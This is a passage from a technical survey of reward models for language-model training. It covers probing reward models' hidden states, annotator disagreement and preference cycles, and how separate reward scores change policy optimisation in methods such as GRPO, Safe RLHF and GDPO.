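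The hidden states may still encode the other five attributes. About 58 per cent of the training examples for helpfulness have the label "helpful", but apparently 72 per cent of the test examples do, so a probe that learned a real signal could still be less accurate than always guessing "helpful". The probes also had very little training, since one pass through the helpfulness data in batches of 128 makes only about 105 updates.

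One result shows that some probes did not use all the information available to them. RM-Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores 79.3 on Hard harmlessness but 67.3 on Easy. The Easy labels are the Hard labels with two of them merged, so a correct Hard label also gives the correct Easy label. A well-trained Easy probe should therefore have scored at least 79.3.

MRMBench is therefore good evidence that a linear head could read harmlessness from these models, and that chat models represent it before any reward training. It can't show whether the other attributes are missing from the hidden state.

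### What a frozen language model already contains

The HelpSteer labels describe single attributes, whereas *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a frozen language model's hidden states reveal which of two replies a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin used 32,000 comparison pairs from HH-RLHF for training and 8,000 for testing.

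A linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 51.8 per cent for always picking the longer reply. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9 per cent. About one point of its gain over the linear probe came from first compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers, and the other 2.3 points came from the nonlinearity. Some of the information is therefore present in a form that a single linear layer can't extract.

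A second network, which saw both replies together, reached 65.6 per cent. Its lead of 0.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0 to 1.4) is too small to show that comparing the replies directly reveals anything more.

For a rough comparison, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained all of a 7-billion-parameter backbone, and their scalar reward model reached 68.2 per cent on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. Annotators disagree on many of these pairs, so no model could come close to 100 per cent. A frozen model may already contain a good part of what reward training extracts from this dataset. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović's experiments only partly support this, because their heads on frozen models did well on some tests but badly on long texts. Kirin also averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens, so Kirin's result may not hold for a head that reads only the final token.

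These figures replace the much higher ones in the paper's first version, which reported 95.2 per cent for a trained evaluator and 84.5 per cent for a linear probe. The third version, dated November 2026, withdraws both. The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. It was right 94.9 per cent of the time when the preferred reply came first, but 19.2 per cent when it came second. Averaging over both orders gives 64.7 per cent. The linear probe's test set contained training examples with the two replies swapped. Errors like these can inflate a probe's accuracy on paired data, so it helps to check that the experimenters scored both orders and kept both orderings of each pair on the same side of the train-test split.

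### Can reward training remove information?

The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the final hidden state only along the head's weight vector, w, so it rewards neither keeping nor erasing information in the other directions. An attribute could still be lost as a side effect, because the backbone's weights change throughout training.

UltraRM-13B is the most suspicious case in MRMBench. Its probe for harmlessness scores 54.5 on Easy, the same as a constant guess, while the Llama 2 chat model listed as its baseline scores 78.1. However, the paper doesn't show that UltraRM started from the chat version of Llama 2, which had safety training. All of UltraRM's other Easy scores also match constant guesses, though they were apparently printed in the wrong columns, so its probes may have failed to train.

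In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), Yang, Ding and colleagues proposed a safeguard. They keep the language-modelling head beside the reward head and train both on the same hidden states, using a weighted sum of the reward loss and a text-generation loss. Predicting the next token depends on every row of the vocabulary matrix, so the text-generation loss pushes the backbone to preserve many directions besides w. A similar combination of losses had already helped Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

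Huo and colleagues probed three of these regularised models, all with Llama 3 8B backbones. They average 75.8 to 76.1 on Easy and 63.8 to 64.3 on Hard, about the same as FsfairX, so they don't seem to retain more of the six attributes. But their training data differ from FsfairX's, and a small benefit could easily go undetected on a benchmark where a constant guess scores 74. A fair test would be to train two models on the same comparisons, one with the text loss and one without, and then probe both.

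### Does the head use what a probe finds?

An accurate probe doesn't show that the reward depends on the attribute. In the toy model from the first section, a probe could detect perfectly whether a response cites its sources, although citing them had no effect on the reward. Probe accuracy also doesn't show the sign of an effect, since a probe for verbosity is equally accurate whether longer answers raise or lower the reward.

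Replacing the head is a more direct test. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM by replacing the head of a frozen reward model with new layers, and accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions rose by 11.7 points. The new layers also had new training data, but because the backbone was frozen, they could only learn to use information already in the hidden states. The old head must have left some useful information unused, although part of it may come from the prompt's hidden state, which only ArmoRM's gate takes as input.

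The MRMBench results support the view that the two models share their hidden states. ArmoRM and FsfairX have identical scores on all six Hard tasks. On Easy they differ by at most 0.2 points, except on helpfulness, where ArmoRM is 1.5 points ahead. If the hidden states are the same, that gap is noise. However, ArmoRM's lower score on RM-Bench suggests that a new head can also stop using information that the old one used well.

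Training a new head requires new judgements. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated a reward head while using its scores to train a policy. They had no new human labels, so for each prompt they treated the response with the highest reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. With a Llama 3 policy, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4 to 31.0 per cent, but in a separate summarisation experiment the win rate fell from 75.3 to 66.9 per cent.

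Their main method, R2M, also gives the head the policy's own hidden states, through an attention layer that selects from them. With this method, the two win rates were 34.5 and 81.6 per cent. When they replaced the policy's hidden states with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 25.4 per cent, so the hidden states contained useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a test set of comparisons also rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 or 78.6 per cent, depending on the policy, although its backbone stayed frozen. Some of the useful information was apparently missing from the reward model's final hidden state, or too hard for its head to extract.

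The angle between an attribute's direction and w shows how strongly a linear head responds to that attribute. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf estimated directions for six concepts from pairs of contrasting texts. In the Skywork model, their cosine similarity with w ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. These overlaps are large compared with that of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, whose cosine similarity with w typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

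It is less clear what the directions represent. Hedging and confidence are nearly opposites, yet both of their directions point towards higher reward (0.245 and 0.261). The six directions probably all reflect some general difference between the contrasting texts.

Nadaf also added each direction to the model's hidden states and measured how much the reward changed. For all six concepts, the increase per unit was 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine. We would expect this pattern if the vector v were added just before the head, because the reward then changes by exactly w · v. The intervention therefore adds little to the evidence from the angles.

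For ArmoRM, the cosines were at most 0.08, but Nadaf used the average of ArmoRM's 19 rows in place of its gate. On a prompt where the gate gives most of the weight to safety, the direction that determines the reward could be very different from that average.

### Where in the network the score forms

A linear head lets us split the reward into contributions from each layer, and split each layer's contribution between its attention and feed-forward parts. The split is exact for a single response if w includes the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. Comparing responses is harder because the divisor differs between them. If the layers' contributions add up to 6 before division for each of two responses, but the divisor is 2 for one and 3 for the other, their rewards are 3 and 2, and the gap comes entirely from the divisor.

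In Skywork, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size after an average of 90 to 93 per cent of the layers, depending on the category of question. In ArmoRM, Nadaf found 64 to 78 per cent, with much more variation between pairs. He thinks the difference reflects ArmoRM's several objectives, but the substitute for the gate could also have affected it.

Even if the gap along w appears only in late layers, the model may have worked out earlier which response is better. An earlier layer may represent this in a different direction, and the last layers may only map it onto w.

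The evidence that these contributions don't predict the effects of swapping components is thin. Nadaf's average correlations are −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each average covers only three pairs of responses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and the individual correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125.

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.60, but swapping the first one changed the reward most, by 30.31. The first layer processes the words themselves, so swapping its output changes the input to every later layer. The large effect therefore doesn't show that the first layer evaluates helpfulness. Nadaf adds that other paths can compensate for a change in a late layer, but nothing later can restore information lost in an early one. The library comes from a single-author preprint posted in April 2026, and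 this comparison needs repeating on many more pairs.

Probes generally work better on later layers. Huo and colleagues tried four layers in each of two General Preference Models, and the last of the four gave the best results. In policy models, Huang, Xia and colleagues found that hidden states were more alike for responses with the same preference label than for responses with different labels, and that this gap widened with depth. However, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* reports estimating expected reward about equally well from every layer tested.

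In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied hidden states, one layer at a time, from the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, and measured how much more probable the preferred response became relative to the rejected one. The effects were strongest in the middle of the network. In a regression on all 16 layers, only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient.

The study used only 80 pairs and a model that generates text, so it is weak evidence about reward models. It is also compatible with the probe results, because a middle layer could do much of the computation while the last layer holds the result in the form that is easiest to read. The usual practice of reading the last layer seems sound.

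### Probe scores and trained policies

Huo and colleagues also checked whether probe accuracy predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama backbones and 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For every attribute, accuracy on the Hard probe correlated above 0.8 with the trained policy's win rate on that attribute against its starting point. For overall win rates, the correlation was 0.89 with MRMBench, 0.78 with RM-Bench and 0.34 with RewardBench.

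This makes MRMBench look useful for choosing between reward models, but it doesn't show that the rewards depended on the attributes. The ten models differ mainly in backbone and amount of data, and more data could improve both the hidden states and the policies without one improvement causing the other. A stricter test would be whether the coherence probe predicts the policy's coherence better than the verbosity probe does.

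Another experiment used the hidden state to decide which rewards to trust. For each of the six attributes, Huo and colleagues grouped labelled examples by their hidden states and computed the centre of each group. During PPO, they discarded any response whose hidden state was at a distance of more than 140 from the nearest centre. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for ordinary PPO and 54.3 per cent when the same number of responses were discarded at random.

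The filter probably works by detecting responses that are unlike the labelled examples, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong. The researchers instead interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on a known attribute, but their own follow-up tests suggest the simpler explanation. The win rate was 63.5 per cent with two groups per attribute and still 63.0 per cent with a single group, whose centre can't distinguish helpful from unhelpful responses.

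The distance is also measured across the whole hidden state, including the directions the head ignores. Two responses can have the same reward but very different distances, so the hidden state can help identify unreliable rewards in a way the score alone cannot.

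## How much of human preference does one score fail to carry?

Even a hidden state that captured everything about a response would not show who will read it. If two people judge the same response differently, a single score can match only one of them or fall in between. The reason they disagree determines whether the score loses anything worth keeping.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What a developer should do |
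|---|---|---|
| Random error | An annotator skims an answer and would judge it differently tomorrow | Average it out |
| Different readings of the task | One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean comforting | Clarify the instructions |
| Different values or tastes | One reader wants a short answer, another a thorough one | Keep the difference |
| Cycles | A person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Keep the cycle if it is stable |

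### Repeated judgements of the same responses

Many preference datasets record only one judgement per pair, so they can't show whether people disagree. HelpSteer2 collected ratings from three to five people for each response. MultiPref, another public dataset, has four judgements for each of its 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

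Wang and colleagues, who developed the diffusion head, analysed both datasets. In HelpSteer2, 43.5 per cent of responses received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a 0-to-4 scale, and 24.3 per cent received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 45.6 per cent of pairs.

These figures don't show that people have different tastes, because ratings for correctness, which should depend much less on taste, spread almost as widely as those for helpfulness (42.0 per cent at least two points apart, and 24.2 per cent both low and high). By contrast, all four annotators agreed on harmlessness for 87.1 per cent of MultiPref pairs, but agreement is easy when both responses are harmless and everyone can choose a tie.

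The level of agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared AI-generated research ideas, two annotators gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time but did not contradict each other 90 per cent of the time. Annotators disagree very little on some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967.

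Wang and colleagues cite agreement of 63 to 73 per cent for three preference datasets, with the lowest figure for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. This limits how well any single score can predict one person's choice. If every pair were equally contentious, 63 per cent agreement would mean that 75.5 per cent of people choose the more popular response, because 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, the more popular response would get only 63 per cent of choices. A scalar model that always identified the more popular response would therefore match between 63 and 75.5 per cent of individual choices. The mismatches would come from a mixture of error and real differences between people.

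### How much could be error

The most direct way to measure error is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again three days later and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent for pairs where they had first marked one response "much better" and 59 per cent where they had marked it "slightly better". With so few judgements, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

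That is about as often as different people agree in the three well-known datasets. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that error could explain much of the disagreement.

A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose four annotators share the same view of a pair but make mistakes. Each picks the better response with probability a, picks the other with probability b, and calls a tie with probability t. At least one annotator lands on each side with probability

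1 − (1 − a)⁴ − (1 − b)⁴ + t⁴.

In MultiPref, about 26 per cent of judgements are ties. In the repeat test, 32 per cent of answers changed. Some of these were reversals and others were switches to a tie, so the result depends on the proportion of each.

| Changed answers in the repeat test | a, b, t | Pairs with annotators on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 points are reversals | 0.59, 0.15, 0.26 | 45% |
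| 14 points are reversals, 18 are ties | 0.67, 0.07, 0.26 | 24% |
| 6 points are reversals, 26 are ties | 0.71, 0.03, 0.26 | 12% |

The observed figure is 45.6 per cent, so error could account for nearly all of the opposed pairs or only about a quarter of them.

Small errors by annotators can also make ratings differ. If annotators rate a response one point too low a quarter of the time and one point too high another quarter, three ratings of the same response will span two points in 28 per cent of cases, and five ratings will do so in 56 per cent. Wang and colleagues recruited extra HelpSteer2 annotators only when the first three differed by more than two points, so 28 per cent is the better guide. One-point errors are less likely to explain the 24.3 per cent of responses with both low and high ratings. If low means 0 or 1 and high means 3 or 4, such errors can produce that pattern only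 when the true rating is 2.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared ratings that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical content. In PRISM, the dataset chosen for its diverse annotators, 20 per cent of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion but had to give a number. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their pairs, which fits the overall 20 per cent only if a few consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs.

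Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same annotator's ratings of the two differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, which suggests that such errors are not random and that averaging would not remove them. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results. The gap in ratings could also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, filtering out inconsistent annotators would also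 remove people with a more permissive view of harm.

### Tastes, values and readings of the task

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to explain why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2's unfiltered ratings. They counted a pair of responses as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was strong. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were contested. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

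The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, then three of the researchers labelled 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common causes were as follows.

| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Formatting | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear prompt | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |
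| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |

An unclear prompt leads to different readings of the task. One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable, and a clearer request would settle which is better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their method can't establish this, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Their list of causes also has no category for careless judgement, since "errors" refers to faults in the responses. Two responses often differ in length, so even a random disagreement could look like a dispute about length. It would help to know how often the same differences appear in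 pairs on which everyone agreed.

Disagreements that depend on who is judging are better evidence of differing values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in DICES, a dataset of safety judgements. Random error wouldn't produce that pattern, and in PluriHarms, annotators' personal traits explained almost none of their inconsistency. *Expert Evaluation* also studied experts who evaluated AI responses about mental health, and attributes their disagreements to different professional frameworks and norms.

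Asking annotators the same question twice can't show whether they disagree because they hold different values or because they interpret the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently, and so will someone who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The difference matters because better instructions could resolve a disagreement about interpretation, whereas a separate reward function for each person would preserve it. Researchers can detect differences in interpretation by interviewing annotators or by testing whether groups respond differently to the same question.

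### How datasets remove disagreement

Developers often remove disagreement before they train a reward model. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues recorded three to five judgements of each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, they kept the three most similar judgements and dropped the pair if those still differed by more than two points, which removed 10 per cent of pairs. They then averaged the three, rounded the result, and dropped another 22 per cent of pairs because the rounded average was zero.

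| Judgements | Three most similar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because they span 4 points |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Dropped, because the average rounds to 0 |
| −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | Kept as "second response better" |

The last row shows that strong dissent can be lost even when a pair stays in the dataset. Someone thought the first response was much better, but the final label doesn't record that.

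Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the last. The increase doesn't show that the annotators were reliable, because selecting annotations that match raises agreement even when the choices are random. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice, and keeping only three matching choices would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale and with fewer annotators, but it still raises agreement.

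This filtering is reasonable because a wide spread may come from careless work, and a model trained on noisy labels may learn less. But Wang and colleagues acknowledged in the original HelpSteer2 paper that disagreement can also reflect subjective preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly used only the 291 pairs with a clear preference, because slight preferences were less consistent.

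Data filtered to remove disagreement can't show how much a scalar head loses. Each remaining pair has one agreed winner, which a scalar can easily represent. A distributional head has no disagreement left to learn from, so a tie between the two heads would be weak evidence about their value on contested responses. The HelpSteer2 comparison of ratings and preferences has this limitation, although it can still show which labels better predict the agreed winner. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that methods designed to preserve diversity can still lose it if they end by selecting one acceptable answer as the target.

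### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained several 8-billion-parameter reward models on data that kept people's disagreements. When people split evenly between two responses, a scalar model trained on everyone's judgements should give both nearly the same score. But the model's score gaps on contested pairs were similar to those on pairs where people agreed.

To measure this, they ranked pairs by each model's estimate of how likely they were to be contested, then computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a contested pair ranks above an agreed one (0.5 is chance). For scalar models, they treated a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement.

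| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy (%), AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy (%), AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3, 0.458 | 68.3, 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all judgements | 64.8, 0.438 | 67.8, 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3, 0.549 | 57.4, 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4, 0.615 | 68.4, 0.582 |
| Classifier over the five ratings | – | 65.9, 0.648 |

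The new loss fits the proportions of annotators who reported strong preferences, slight preferences and ties. Unlike the original loss, it also allows the two responses' scores to be correlated during training.

The scalar models did slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because contested responses often differ in obvious ways, such as length, and the models have learned to reward one side of that difference. The new head detected some disagreement without losing accuracy. But even the best result, 0.648, means the classifier would rate an agreed pair as more likely to be contested than a contested pair about a third of the time.

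Benchmarks that use language models as judges can hide the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref, and it picked a winner for 73.8 per cent of contested pairs and 73.1 per cent of pairs that annotators agreed on. A benchmark with such a judge would give a reward model no credit for correctly scoring a contested pair as close.

### Do people's preferences form cycles?

No scalar can represent a cycle, but there is little direct evidence that people's judgements of language models contain stable cycles. The classic evidence of cycles comes from Amos Tversky, who reported in 1969 that some people systematically violated transitivity when choosing between specially designed gambles. One rule that produces such violations is a lexicographic semiorder, in which people compare options on one attribute and turn to another only if the difference is too small to matter. The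 reader in the earlier example, who chose the more accurate answer unless the accuracies were close, followed this rule.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow participants to have different true preference orders. *Risky decision making* (2016) raises a related problem, citing a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. If a person switches between several consistent rankings, choices made at different times can form a cycle even though the person never holds a cyclic preference.

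Random error also creates cycles. Suppose someone truly ranks A above B and B above C but gets each comparison wrong with probability e. The three answers form a cycle with probability

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If people made errors in 20 per cent of comparisons, 16 per cent of triples would be cyclic. A count of cycles therefore means little unless the same cycles recur when people repeat the comparisons.

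Most preference data can't be used for such a test, which requires one person to compare three responses to the same prompt in all three pairings, preferably more than once. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, and MultiPref averages about two pairs per prompt. The cycles used to test the General Preference Model can't be used either, because Zhang and colleagues constructed them from GPT-4's ratings, as Huang and colleagues later did for their hybrid model.

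Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three annotators are enough. If each of the three ranked three responses at random, a cycle would occur 5.6 per cent of the time. Real disagreements are not random, however. If people differ only about length and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, the majority preferences of an odd number of people can't form a cycle, because the favourite of the person with the median ideal beats every other response. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, so many contested pairs may create no cycles.

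There is more evidence about AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, the rate of cycles was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. By the formula above, error rates of about 5, 14 and 19 per cent would be enough to produce these figures without any stable cyclic preference. *ELSPR* (2025) finds that AI judges are prone to cycles when responses are almost equally good, as one would expect from error, but also when the responses have different strengths.

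According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a language model's cyclic choices can come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, which is the explanation May's work suggests for people. If human annotators' cyclic choices also come from such a mixture, a separate score for each ordering would represent their preferences without a pairwise model, as long as the system could tell which ordering applied.

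## Does keeping several scores change the model that is trained?

Users see the answers of a policy trained on a reward model's scores, not the scores themselves, so recording several attributes, or several people's preferences, helps users only if it changes the policy.

### From a score to an update

PPO needs a critic to estimate whether a response did better than expected. Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead, which samples several responses to one prompt and compares their rewards. If response i gets reward R_i, its advantage is

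A_i = (R_i − the group's mean) / (the group's standard deviation).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Subtracting the mean reward removes the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 10. When all the responses are about equally good, the policy therefore learns mostly from the reward model's noise.

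Optimisation also magnifies errors that barely affect a benchmark score. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores one response in a thousand above every good one. A test pair contains such a response about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the error hardly affects accuracy. Best-of-n sampling returns a bad response 0.4 per cent of the time with four samples and 63 per cent of the time with 1,000.

In reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model ρ, the best possible policy is

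π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds by about 22,000. If the original model writes that response once in 10,000 attempts and all other responses have equal rewards, the best policy writes it 69 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

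Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised against the smaller models. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, which measures how far the policy has moved. The gain in gold score was close to

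d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty's). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, although the smaller model's score keeps rising. In 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with a comparison-only reward in their tests of joint training.

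A reward vector doesn't prevent this if the policy receives only a fixed weighted sum of its scores, as it did with the diffusion head. Separate scores can make a difference if training uses them separately, for example by changing their weights as the policy changes.

### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used one score as the goal and another as a constraint. Crowdworkers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or harmful using a list of 14 kinds of harm. A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss. A cost model C learned from the harmlessness labels with

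loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse · C_worse) − log σ(s_better · C_better).

Here "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe ones below it, which gives the cost a fixed zero point.

Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin d at or below zero. In practice, it maximises R − λC, raising the weight λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under.

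Three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, cut the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. But each round added new labels, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the constraint alone.

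A better test compared the adaptive λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive λ.

The adaptive weight may have performed better simply because a good fixed weight is hard to guess. Suppose a prompt has a harmful answer with reward 3 and cost 2, and a safe answer with reward 1 and cost −1. The original model gives each answer half the time, β is 0.1, and the safety margin is zero.

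| Fixed weight on cost | Share of harmful answers in the best policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 1.98 |
| 0.69 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 1 | Under 0.01% | −1.00 |

An adaptive weight would settle near 0.69, and a developer who had started with that value would get the same policy. With the penalty included, the constraint therefore sets the right weight automatically, but a single score could also have produced the resulting policy.

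In this example, a third of the policy's answers are harmful, yet it meets the limit because the negative costs of the safe answers bring down the average. Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every response, but they limited the average instead because the stricter version is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit, and proposes a method with probabilistic guarantees. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, leaving its weights unchanged.

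Separate labels may have mattered as much as the constraint. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of safety judgements, but on only 61.7 per cent of overall preferences. Training a policy on those overall preferences made it more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The labels and the training method both differed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

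### Normalising each score separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when a developer adds several rewards before normalising them. Their method normalises each reward within the group first, then adds the results. The table shows the advantages for two responses judged on two pass-or-fail criteria.

| Criteria passed by the two responses | Add, then normalise (GRPO) | Normalise, then add (GDPO) |
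|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

(The paper's values are 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of criteria.

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation gives it a weight that depends on how much that reward varies across the policy's current responses. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't supply that weight. But GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two responses pass only the first criterion and a third passes only the second. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, but with equal weights, each response's two normalised scores are opposites and add up to zero.

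One test of GDPO trained a model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct formatting. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Both methods used the same rewards and data. However, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately also gave formatting more weight. A test of GRPO with rescaled rewards would show how much of the gain came from this extra weight.

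Preserving more distinctions isn't enough on its own. If GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, totals of 0 and 1 produce different advantages from totals of 0 and 2. But in the tool-calling test, the model trained this way had an accuracy of 29.3 per cent and never produced the correct format.

### Making correctness a condition

In their maths experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, the models learned to write short answers, but their accuracy fell at first. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

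A gate that gives the length point only for correct answers worked better. With it, a short wrong answer gets nothing. This gate is a fixed rule, unlike ArmoRM's learned network. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 difficult maths problems.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Answers over the length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
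| GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, but more answers exceeded the limit. Switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy by 2.9 points without the gate and 4.4 with it. On the other four maths tests, GDPO with the gate led GRPO with the gate by 0.2 to 3.0 points.

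The gate doesn't require separate scores during training. A wrong answer gets 0, a long correct one gets 1 and a short correct one gets 2, and a scalar reward model could learn this single score. These experiments used automatic checks as rewards, so they don't show how accurately a learned head would score the same qualities.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, show that separate normalisation can itself cause harm. They trained a language model with about 30 billion parameters on correctness, reasoning quality as rated by another language model, and a conciseness score for an answer of L tokens:

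S = 1 − 0.5 × L / (16,384 + L).

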